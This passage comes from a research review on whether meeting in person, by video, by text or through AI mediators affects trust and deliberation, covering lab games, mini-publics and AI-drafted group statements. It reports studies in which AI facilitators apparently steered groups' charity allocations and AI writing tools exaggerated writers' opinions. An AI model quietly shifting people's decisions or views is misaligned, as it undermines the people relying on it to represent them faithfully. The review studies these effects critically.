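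A success rate of 66% is surprisingly high, though. In Amsterdam, people who talked for two minutes without making promises showed only a weak ability to tell cooperators from defectors. The in-person group also had more men (about 60%, compared with 44% on video), although White and colleagues found no sign that this explained the result. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can we judge cooperativeness over Zoom?* describes two experiments with the same outcome, one of which may be this one. In the second, software that adjusted people's gaze to simulate eye contact made no noticeable difference. A replication by another research team would make the finding much more convincing.

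Video seems to do less harm to judgements of personality. Young (2024) describes a study by Marie-Catherine Mignault and colleagues in which 938 strangers met in pairs over Zoom to get to know each other and another 306 did so in person. According to UBC Okanagan's *Can meeting by Zoom affect a first impression* (2024), people judged each other about as accurately overall in both settings, but accuracy differed for some traits, such as extraversion. They may have used different clues on Zoom, such as clutter or a wall of books behind the other person. A poor connection also affected participants negatively, which is a concern if an agency interviews people who can't afford good broadband.

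Both results can be right, because talkative people usually show it within five minutes, while selfish people have good reason to hide their selfishness. The officer's task is closer to judging selfishness, but predicting what a stranger will give is still very different from judging whether a deposit was a loan from the claimant's sister. A bank statement or a call to the sister would probably be better evidence of the loan than the claimant's face.

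*How video calls affect mimicry and trust during interactions* (Diana, Juárez-Mora and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller experiment that paired each of 27 people with an actor who yawned, scratched, bit a lip and touched their own face on cue. Every participant met the actor in person, on a live video call and in a pre-recorded video, in varying order, and played rounds of the trust game in each setting. Participants copied and trusted the actor about as much on the live call as in person, but did both less with the recording.

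This suggests that live contact may matter more than being in the same room. However, the analysis included only 20 people, after technical failures, a dropout and the removal of two people who had guessed the experiment's purpose. With so few, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between video and meeting in person. An actor following instructions is also a poor substitute for a partner who is deciding whether to be honest.

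### Why the results conflict

*The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior* (Walther, 2025) reviewed 21 economic experiments. When people could discuss the game beforehand, groups that met in person cooperated at least as much as groups that used text, and sometimes more. The disadvantage of communicating remotely was smaller with video. Walther found no clear mechanism for the advantage of meeting in person. Only five of the comparisons with meeting in person involved video, while twelve involved text, so the field has little evidence on video.

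The opportunity to cheat explains part of the pattern. Walther describes an experiment in which the gap between text and face-to-face talk disappeared once players' own interests no longer conflicted with the group's, which suggests that people who used text understood the game. In another experiment, the gap was no longer significant when players could punish free riders. The Hawaiian groups played ten rounds with the same people after talking, so they could punish a cheat by contributing less. But players in the Hawaiian trust game could not retaliate, and text did just as well there.

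What people say may matter more than the medium they use. In *The Medium or the Message?*, participants in a trust game sent much more money when they could talk about anything than when the researchers restricted their topics. The richness of the medium made no significant difference. If one medium leads people to discuss the game or make promises, researchers may mistake the effect of those words for an effect of the medium.

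In *Nonverbal content and trust*, Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn (2021) recorded messages that people had delivered face-to-face, then gave new participants the same words as text, sound or video. Sound and video both produced more trust than text, with little difference between them overall. Voice alone increased trust when the message included a promise, but without a promise, only voice and picture together made a significant difference.

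That is good evidence that text loses something, at least in one-way messages, but it doesn't show that the extra trust was deserved. With sound alone, women trusted other women more than they trusted men, although this did not match how trustworthy the women and men were. The difference disappeared when they could also see the speaker. An agency that replaced its online form with phone calls might gain trust but also introduce a bias.

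Anonymity seems a weaker explanation for these conflicts. The anonymous chat in Hawaii worked at least as well as Facebook, where people could see each other's names and photographs, and in Amsterdam, seeing a partner's face hardly affected cooperation. Anonymity may matter more for honesty. Walther found some evidence that people lie more in anonymous text than face-to-face, and that the difference shrinks when they use their voices.

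Participants' age might explain why recent experiments found better results for text than Balliet's older ones, because students now have far more practice with it. Age can't explain much of the disagreement among the recent experiments, since nearly all of them used young adults. A 70-year-old claimant who rarely types might lose much more than a young adult would by moving from an interview to a chat window, but none of these experiments compared age groups.

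Longer contact might help people using text, because typing is slow and a group needs time to reach an agreement. The Hawaiian groups had ten minutes, while the video experiments by White and colleagues and by Nieken and Reuscher allowed five. But none of these experiments varied the length while keeping the medium the same. Small samples are a more certain problem, because several findings of "no difference" come from too few groups or pairs to rule out a useful advantage for meeting in person.

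Text now seems adequate for agreeing on a simple plan, at least among young people who use it every day. Hearing a voice probably adds some trust. The main argument for meeting in person is that people judge strangers' generosity more accurately face to face, and most of the evidence for this comes from one group of researchers.

### Strangers who will never meet again

The researchers tried to keep relationships out of the laboratory. White and colleagues sent away pairs who knew each other and kept participants from running into each other on the way out. Nieken and Reuscher told their teams that they would not meet again, and dropped teams in which any members already knew each other. These precautions make it easier to isolate the effect of the medium, but they remove most of the reasons people have for trusting each other outside a laboratory.

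A claimant may have dealt with the agency for years and may need it again next month. She may remember an officer who helped her, or one who lost her documents. That history could make the medium matter less, since she already knows what to expect, or matter more, if she is suspicious and takes a short message from the agency as another dismissal.

A claimant also has more at stake and less choice than a sender in a trust game, who can keep her $10 and go home. The claimant has to apply even if she doesn't trust the officer. The two players in a game usually face similar risks, but if the officer refuses a claim, only the claimant has to live without the money. Trials of public deliberation at least give people a real issue to discuss, while the games give them only a payoff table. Players in the games also spoke or wrote for themselves, so the results may not carry over to messages that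 an AI writes on someone's behalf.

White and colleagues leave open whether one meeting in person would be enough to make later contact by video work as well as meeting in person. A benefits agency could use the answer, because a single interview costs much less than handling every query in person. To find out, the agency could randomly choose some new claimants for a first interview in person, then deal with everyone by phone or video afterwards. It could then compare how many errors it later found in the two groups' claims and how much the claimants trusted their officers.

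## Randomised comparisons of public deliberation in the room and online

Members of a mini-public discuss a real question, such as whether to cut fuel tax, usually for hours or days. In recent trials in Britain and Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person or online. The online groups did about as well on most measures, though people liked meeting in person more. Neither team reported whether participants came to trust each other.

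### How a mini-public works

Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describe how the Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 recruited its participants, which was a typical procedure. The organisers wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen people, and 2,333 volunteered after the first letter. The organisers then drew lots among the volunteers within groups defined by sex, age, education, language and electoral district, so that the 671 who took part would resemble the country. The match was good, but people aged 18 to 34 were overrepresented, at 39% of participants and 24% of the population. Quotas also can't correct for the traits that make some people more willing to spend a weekend on politics.

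A week before the discussions, participants received a booklet of facts and arguments about four proposals: to allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, to legalise cannabis, to keep fuel prices reasonable by lowering tax, and to abolish an annual tax on diesel cars. They spent a weekend in discussion groups of about ten. Trained moderators stayed neutral and stepped in only if the conversation stalled, somebody dominated it or stayed silent, or people became disrespectful. The groups also wrote questions for experts, who answered them in three hearings. Participants filled in three surveys before the discussions and one afterwards, and received €200.

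This format, called Deliberative Polling, comes from the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants don't have to agree on anything. The result is the change in their survey answers, whereas a citizens' assembly writes recommendations.

### What earlier comparisons could not separate

People who choose to discuss politics online may differ from people who go to meetings. *Online versus face-to-face deliberation* (Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini, 2012) used a 2003 telephone survey of Americans who had recently discussed a public issue at a meeting, online or both. Compared with meetings, online discussions produced more negative emotions, but respondents also found them more diverse in race and political opinion. About 54% of those who had met in person said their group had reached a decision, compared with 30% of those who had talked online.

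Only 105 people in the survey had deliberated online, in the chat rooms and message boards of the time. Their discussions probably also had a different purpose, since neighbours who call a meeting about a dangerous junction want a decision, while people on a message board may only want to argue. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the same people discussed the same question by video.

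A randomised trial in 2012 dealt with self-selection but introduced other problems. The American Institutes for Research, working for a US government health agency, asked people whether patients and doctors should be able to choose any treatment, whatever the evidence shows, or whether society should ever limit their choices. It randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of discussion, in which 961 people took part, or to a group of 377 who only read the background material.

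Researchers later counted how many words each person contributed and calculated a Gini index, which is 0 if everyone says the same amount and 1 if one person says everything. In a group of four, for example, shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 0.33, while shares of 46%, 30%, 17% and 7% give 0.43.

| Kind of discussion | Gini index for words spoken |
|---|---|
| One two-hour meeting in person | 0.35 |
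| Two meetings in person, with a text forum in the week between | 0.37 (in the meetings) |
| Four 75-minute voice sessions online | 0.44 |
| Two and a half days in person | 0.45 |

The online sessions were less equal than the short meetings but about as equal as the long one. Participants' ratings of equality followed roughly the same pattern. But because the formats also differed in length and moderation, the trial can't show how much of the difference was due to the medium. The student moderators online did very little, while the in-person groups had active moderators.

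The text forum allows a closer comparison, because the same people used it and attended the meetings. Among those who posted, contributions were less equal on the forum (0.47) than in the meetings (0.35). Women in this group said less than men in the meetings, but the two did not differ significantly on the forum. White participants posted more than others on the forum but did not speak more in the meetings. Moving a discussion online may therefore help one group to speak and discourage another.

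### Nesta's 36 workshops

The British innovation foundation Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services between July and November 2025, and reported on them in *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up*. It held 18 in person, in Newcastle, Birmingham and London, and 18 online, and randomly assigned 280 people to them. Every workshop lasted three and a half hours and used the same material, discussion guide and core team of facilitators.

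Nesta compared four outcomes: how participants rated the quality of the deliberation, how effective they thought the process was, how much they enjoyed it, and how much their attitudes to AI changed. Its analysis accounted for people in the same workshop influencing each other, so eight people in one unusually good session did not count as eight separate pieces of evidence.

The quality score combined three questions: whether everyone had the chance to contribute, whether people with different views could explain them, and whether participants listened to one another. It averaged 4.76 out of 5, with no significant difference between in-person and online workshops. Nesta also found no detectable difference in how effective participants thought the process was. Across five attitudes, including trust in public-sector AI and comfort with it, participants became more positive by an average of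 0.39 points on a 1-to-5 scale, with a similar change in both formats.

The exception was enjoyment, which participants rated 9.26 out of 10 for the in-person workshops and 8.75 for the online ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but Nesta concludes that the greater enjoyment will rarely justify the extra cost of meeting in person.

Nesta has an interest in this conclusion because it invites organisations to commission deliberations from it and ran the workshops on its own digital platform, Zeitgeist. It acknowledges that the results may not hold for Zoom or Teams. People in the room also used Zeitgeist, so the trial provides little evidence about meetings without screens.

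### Why finding no difference does not show equality

The quality score had a ceiling effect, which left almost no room for one format to score higher than the other. The average was 4.76 out of 5, so even a perfect meeting could have scored only 0.24 points above it. A participant who gives an online workshop 5 because everyone listened politely can't give 6 to a meeting where people understood each other far better. Nesta acknowledges the problem for this measure.

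It then argues that because the trial was sensitive enough to detect a half-point difference in enjoyment, any difference it missed on other questions is probably smaller. This doesn't follow, because a trial's sensitivity depends on how much people's answers vary and how much room the scale leaves for answers to rise or fall, and both can differ between questions.

Half a point on a ten-point scale takes up about as much of the scale as 0.2 points on a five-point one. If in-person workshops had scored 4.86 for quality and online ones 4.66, the online groups would have fallen more than twice as far short of a perfect score (0.34 points, compared with 0.14). Answers bunched near the top of a scale also vary less, so the trial might have been able to detect a gap of this size, but Nesta gives no margin of error that would show whether it could.

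The trial was not especially sensitive even to differences in enjoyment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true difference could be from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. If it is the half-point that Nesta measured, an identical trial would fail to detect it about one time in four.

The attitude scores were not near the ceiling, but the comparison between formats may also be imprecise. If individual changes in attitude had a standard deviation of 0.7 points (an invented but plausible figure), then with about 140 people in each format, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 0.16 points either way. The trial could then have found no significant difference even if attitudes shifted by 0.31 points in one format and 0.47 in the other, about 50% more.

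To show that online deliberation is as good as meeting in person, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a disadvantage would matter, then show that their results rule out one that large. The MASAI breast-screening trial did this for interval cancers, but Nesta reports no such limit. Nesta's results are good evidence that well-run online workshops can satisfy people and change their attitudes, but weaker evidence that meeting in person would have added nothing.

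### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

The Finnish organisers randomly divided their 671 participants among three settings. In one, 200 people met at a hotel in Helsinki with human moderators. Another 234 talked on Zoom with the same moderators. The other 237 used a video platform from Stanford University where software managed the discussion. Online participants could see each other and used their own names.

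Grönlund and Herne report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that participants in all three settings learned about the topics, changed their opinions in the same direction and became less polarised. They found "slight differences" in how much people changed, but concluded that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall.

Jäske (2024), a researcher on the project, presented the average support for each proposal in each setting before the team finished its statistical analysis. The averages are from before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10.

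| Proposal | In person | Zoom, human moderator | Online, automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of rooms for drug users | 5.7 to 6.7 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 5.5 to 6.2 |
| Legal cannabis | 4.1 to 5.6 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.4 |
| Reasonable fuel prices | 7.0 to 5.2 | 7.3 to 5.9 | 7.5 to 7.1 |
| No diesel car tax | 6.0 to 4.2 | 6.2 to 5.0 | 6.2 to 5.5 |

People who met in person changed the most on all four proposals. Their averages moved by about 1.5 points per proposal, compared with 1.0 on Zoom and 0.8 with the automated moderator. "Slight" seems to understate this difference, though some of it may be due to chance. The same people answered all four questions, so the consistent pattern is weaker evidence than four separate trials would be.

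The larger change in the hotel may have come from more convincing arguments or from more pressure to fit in, so it isn't necessarily a better one. People there don't seem to have learned more facts. In a quiz, the share of correct answers rose by 24 percentage points in person, 26 on Zoom and 20 with the automated moderator. Participants as a whole reported little pressure to agree, averaging 2.1 out of 10, but people don't always notice such pressure.

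Grönlund and colleagues report that 70% of people who met in person were very satisfied, compared with 46% on Zoom and 39% with the automated moderator. Counting the very and fairly satisfied together gives 95% in person, 93% on Zoom and 83% with the automated moderator. The combined figures hide most of the advantage of meeting in person, especially over Zoom, because nearly everyone in those two groups was at least fairly satisfied.

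Some of that advantage may have come from the hotel stay, because the organisers paid for people's rooms, meals and travel. But not all of the hotel's effect should be treated as separate from the deliberation, because eating together gave people more time to talk, which may be one way meeting in person helps.

People who met in person also rated the discussions more highly and said their understanding of other people's perspectives improved more. Ratings were high in every setting, but Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the setting affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was, though not people's chances of forming an opinion. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, quotes Grönlund as saying that the setting did not seem to affect opinions or people's experience significantly, but the final report supports this only for opinions.

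The report's evidence on whether participants came to understand opposing perspectives better is also limited, because they judged their own improvement afterwards. Someone who enjoyed the weekend may overestimate how well she now understands her opponents. In a stronger test, participants would state their opponents' case and the opponents would grade how well they did.

*The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, compares surveys from before and after the weekend on perspective-taking, political trust, and people's sense that they can influence politics. The conference abstract gives no results, so it does not show whether meeting in person increased political trust.

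### A discussion that moderates itself

In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the Stanford platform, which they helped to build. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Participants see and hear each other by video, but normally only one person has the floor. To speak, a participant clicks a button to join a queue that everyone can see, then gets 45 seconds. Participants can also interrupt for 15 seconds if something is urgent.

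If a participant says nothing for about three minutes, the software privately prompts them to speak, sometimes by suggesting an argument that the group has barely discussed. Any participant can ask the group to vote on moving to the next topic. If the group runs 20% over its time on a topic, the software usually moves it on even without a vote. The software also flags abusive language to human supervisors, who can silence or remove a participant. It doesn't give opinions, correct false statements or summarise the discussion, so it does much less than the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues examine.

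These rules give everyone the same chance to speak. Yet Jäske reports that the Finnish participants rated the automated moderator as the least fair, and that its groups felt least heard and least able to say what they really thought. The queue may be one reason, because by the time someone reaches the front, the others may have moved on from the remark she wanted to answer. A human moderator can also show the whole group that she has noticed a quiet person, while only that person sees a private message from the software.

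Gelauff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were about as satisfied with the platform as with comparable in-person deliberations. The Finnish result deserves more weight because the organisers assigned people to settings at random, whereas the earlier study compared separate events. They also mention a second randomised comparison, in Nepal, where the online groups used only audio. Gelauff and colleagues say the Finnish findings on opinion change "mostly hold" there too, despite more technical difficulties.

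The platform's best-known success is a deliberation on climate and energy in 2021. A representative sample of 962 Americans discussed the subject in 104 small groups, and a separate control group of 661 only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more on many of them, and Democrats became more willing to accept new nuclear power plants. Compared with the control group, participants' views changed significantly on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions.

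A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely than similar people in the control group to want Democrats to control Congress. This suggests that the discussions helped some people connect their policy views with their vote.

Because the experiment had a control group, it is good evidence that deliberating online changes people's minds. But nobody discussed the questions in person, so it can't show whether a meeting would have changed their views more. The closest comparison is a three-day in-person meeting that the same research team held in 2019. According to CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, that meeting had large effects on turnout and voting nearly a year later, but its effects on policy views were significant only in the short term. The meeting covered different subjects in a different political year, so comparing the two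 events can't isolate the effect of deliberating in person.

The same limit applies to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which studies how participants influence each other's opinions in three large events on the platform. It compares people who deliberated online with people who did not deliberate, although it describes the platform as reproducing the essential features of in-person deliberative polls.

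### Trust in whom?

Nesta measured trust in public-sector AI, and the Finnish surveys measured trust in politics. Both are closer to institutional trust than to trust between participants. Unlike the laboratory games, neither trial had participants risk something on each other's honesty.

Kim, Dale and Tsoir make the same distinction in a study of a Meta-sponsored online forum about chatbots. They describe earlier findings as mixed on whether mini-publics increase either kind of trust. If meeting in person does not reliably build trust, an online format could match it on trust because neither has much effect.

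Nesta's closest measure of trust between participants was a question about whether they listened to one another. But listening is only one reason to trust someone, and the answers formed part of the score with the ceiling problem. Nesta's finding of no difference therefore doesn't cover trust between participants, which is the benefit that matters most here. Nesta still sees good reasons to meet in person when the subject is sensitive, when participants have particular access or support needs, or when organisers need to build trusting relationships with them.

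Gelauff and colleagues are similarly cautious, although they built an online platform. They say that people find companionship and further understanding during coffee breaks and shared meals, which they have not been able to reproduce online. This is their observation from running many deliberations, and they have not tested it experimentally. It fits the Finnish results, but so does the simpler explanation that participants enjoyed the free hotel stay.

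Meeting in person also excludes some people. Organisers of the 2019 meeting helped participants get leave from work and find childcare, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. An online session is easier for a carer or someone who can't travel, but harder for someone without a quiet room or much experience with computers. Gelauff and colleagues add that people who can join with a click may also drop out more easily.

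A benefits agency that wanted 300 claimants' views on a new rule could reasonably consult them online, provided it helped those who struggle with the technology. It would have more reason to pay for in-person meetings if it wanted claimants and officers to work together for a year on how it handles disputed claims, because they would need to believe each other about things that neither side could easily check.

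## Experiments in which AI carries the exchange between people

In the trials of public deliberation, participants chose their own words, even where software decided whose turn it was to speak. An AI can take over much more of an exchange by polishing a claimant's letter, moderating a meeting between claimants and officers, drafting a position that everyone might accept, or arguing a claimant's case in her absence.

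### Messages written with AI

An officer who has lost a claimant's documents might ask a chatbot to help her apologise. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether and how admitting such help changes how people judge the sender. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a message from him. Some saw a label saying that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. ChatGPT had written every message, so the label was the only difference.

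In the first experiment, 119 people rated how likely a warm person would be to write the message, and how likely a cold person would be, each from 1 to 9. The researchers turned the two ratings into a score:

warmth score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

Someone who answers 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one gives the message a score of 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. Without the label, an apology averaged 0.75 and a message blaming the participant averaged 0.39. With the label, both averaged 0.50.

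In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| Message | Without label | With AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens what a message reveals about its sender's character, good or bad. The evidence is much stronger for messages that reflect well on the sender, because the small rises in ratings for boasts and blame could easily be due to chance. But if the label simply made people dislike John, it should have lowered those ratings too. When the researchers asked why he had used AI, participants mostly thought he needed help finding the words, and few thought he didn't care.

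An AI-labelled apology from the benefits agency might therefore do little to repair a relationship. But the scenarios were imagined and concerned a friend. A claimant waiting for her money may care more about whether the officer finds the documents.

Disclosing AI use also seems to lower trust in other settings. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied tasks ranging from communication to art. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently trusted people less if they admitted using AI. Schilke and Reimann found that neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

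In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann say that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their AI use later than if they disclose it themselves. The researchers don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes more common.

### What readers infer when nobody tells them

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied readers who did not know AI was involved. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then wrote a version from each writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The writers edited this version until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose whether they preferred it or their own paragraph.

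More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted versions 23.4 points more informative, and the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Writers also seemed friendlier, less angry, richer and better educated. The AI changed impressions most where the original writing was weakest, so the writers seemed more alike.

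If a claimant explained her circumstances this way, she would seem calmer and more confident to the officer than she would in person. That could help a claimant whom officers would otherwise dismiss because she writes badly. It would also remove some of the hesitation and anger that an officer might notice in an interview and interpret, rightly or wrongly.

The writers were the humans in the loop. They could change the text however they liked, and they knew their own opinions better than any reviewer could. They edited only 23% of the AI's drafts, mostly lightly, and clearly preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet most said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about such effects did not reliably make them edit more or prefer the AI's version less.

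Their approvals were not necessarily careless, however. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own writing did. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion as the difference from the writer's own paragraph, but someone who writes awkwardly may seem less sure on paper than she is.

The researchers also tried to reduce the exaggeration. Asking the AI to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Generating several drafts and picking the one a trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by about half. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%, so a company that sells writing tools would have little reason to make that change. The share fell partly because the chosen drafts also seemed less clear and confident.

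In a further experiment, 802 readers played the trust game as senders and could send up to 20 pence to the author of each paragraph. On average, they sent 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence for paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and 0.58 pence where it had changed them little.

The writers had probably done nothing to deserve the extra trust, since everyone in the main experiment had produced both kinds of paragraph. Together with the work on disclosure, this means people have a reason to hide their use of AI, because it can increase others' trust in them when undetected but reduce it once discovered.

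### An AI that moderates the group

Disclosing that an AI is involved may undermine its help less when it moderates a discussion than when it writes an apology, because people can use a good argument whoever makes it, while an apology depends on the person being sorry. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes two randomised chatroom experiments with a bot that looked for arguments nobody had made and added them. Participants then discussed a wider range of arguments, even when they knew the bot was an AI. This does not necessarily mean that they trusted each other more.

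*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested AI moderators, which it calls facilitators, in discussions about how to divide real donations. The researchers put 879 people into groups of three. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 in line with the final choices, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

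In the first study, 204 people tried facilitators built on three different AI models. In the second, 675 people had one round with no facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but the groups already agreed closely without it, so agreement could not have risen much. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. In the chat records, however, messages were no more evenly shared among group members, and people wrote slightly fewer of them, about 14 per round instead of 15. Participants' average rating of whether they had felt heard and understood was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either AI.

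The AI also seems to have changed where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that stepped in to fix problems than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. These differences were sizeable, since an average charity received a third of a round's budget. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", although nobody had told the AI to favour any charity.

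They think it happened because the AI repeated the divisions that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. Suppose one person suggests giving a charity only 10% and the other two haven't answered yet. If the AI repeats the 10% in a summary, the other two have a number to start from, and one person's suggestion looks more like the group's position.

The steering result was exploratory. The second study alone allowed 18 comparisons of a charity's share with a particular AI to its share with no AI, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance. The difference for the Global Fund for Women is too strong to dismiss as chance (p < 0.001), but it needs to be replicated. A human facilitator who summarises a discussion might also steer it this way, but the study had none for comparison.

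Parisi and colleagues also claim that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the AI steered the result, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust. The claim seems to be based on participants' preferences and written comments. Even so, participants clearly liked a facilitator that was probably influencing their decisions, which is a good reason not to judge such tools by satisfaction alone.

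### How the Habermas Machine drafts a common position

Tessler and colleagues use an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as their main example. Much of the same team at Google DeepMind had built it and published the results in 2024. Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each:

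1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on her paragraph.
4. The system treats these predictions as votes and holds a simulated election.
5. Participants see the leading statements and rank them themselves, which decides the group's first statement.
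6. Each participant writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. Participants rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the first one.

The simulated election can favour a compromise over statements with more first-choice support. Take an invented example with three candidates. Statement A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18. The model predicts these rankings:

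| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters of a change | A | B | C |
| One more cautious supporter | B | A | C |
| Two opponents | C | B | A |

B has only one first-choice vote, while A and C have two each. But the system can use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Three of the five participants prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins.

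If the model has misjudged the cautious supporter and she prefers A to B, then A beats each of the others by three votes to two and should have won, so one wrong prediction out of five has changed the result. The participants can correct this when they vote, but only if A is among the statements they see. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions so that people can correct them. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would matter in a benefits office.

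In the 2024 experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while a person took several minutes. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views by how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority views more weight. Participants reported almost no unwanted pressure to agree, and usually felt that they had influenced the result.

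### What participants lose by never meeting

The human mediators also worked in writing, so the 2024 experiments did not test what a mediator could achieve with everyone in one room. Participants communicated only through the mediator, whether human or AI. Tessler and colleagues say that this can make people more candid, since nobody needs to know who holds which view. But they acknowledge that it leaves little opportunity to build trust, empathy or reciprocity.

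How much this matters depends on the purpose. Two political parties that need to agree on a paragraph may not need to like each other, but after a conflict, trust may be the main aim. Tessler and colleagues add that a policy everyone supports may still fail if the people who must carry it out don't trust each other. They leave open whether these social ties are necessary for a good proposal, or for people to keep accepting it.

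Their main counterargument is that a decision may affect more people than can fit in a meeting. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check the statement at every stage. This seems a reasonable way to consult claimants about a new rule, though the 2024 experiments tested only small groups. It would be less useful to a claimant and an officer who disagree about a bank deposit, since they could talk to each other directly.

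A Finnish experiment in spring 2026 may show how AI drafting affects a discussion in which people also talk to each other. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes how 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups for about two hours, with a trained facilitator. A language model helped them write recommendations on how students should use AI. The students' feedback was very positive, but Kulha and colleagues will publish the results on the AI's effects later.

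*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes an experiment that separately varies whether participants use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to combine their views. The experiment also measures changes in trust. All the groups met online, so even the full results won't show how AI-assisted drafting compares with meeting in person. One of the students' recommendations was that courses keep some face-to-face discussion without AI.

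### Getting people to accept a decision they dislike

An AI can also pass on people's experiences instead of merging their opinions. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether this leads to "losers' consent", the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. In the study, 181 Americans voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers then told every participant that all three decisions had gone against them.

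About half of the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a display of other participants, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers could read about these people's experiences and hear recordings of their voices. Each viewer looked at about four people and listened for about six minutes.

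| Outcome | Effect of the display, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the decision came about | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply with the decision | 0.34 (p = 0.06) |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 (p = 0.06) |

These figures apply to people who had not done the interview. Among those who had, the effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, leaving only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who have invested more in a process may react worse when the outcome goes against them. If so, the display would be least useful to someone like the claimant, who has already explained her circumstances at length. Although no human was listening, the interview did make people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations.

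The comparison group saw almost nothing except the decision, and one of its members called the experience "so impersonal". A plain table of votes or a short written explanation might also have increased trust, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from hearing other people's stories. The display did not reliably make participants more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, and one participant felt no connection to a stranger "just by hearing a story".

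The researchers had also decided the results in advance, and to make a defeat believable, they chose which people to display so that average support matched the result. People who favoured the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while opponents saw a crowd that mostly favoured it. This was a sensible way to study losing, but the display increased trust in a vote that had not really taken place. A benefits agency could use such a display to help people understand a fair rule, but it could also use one to make people accept a rule that is unfair.

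### Delegates that speak for an absent person

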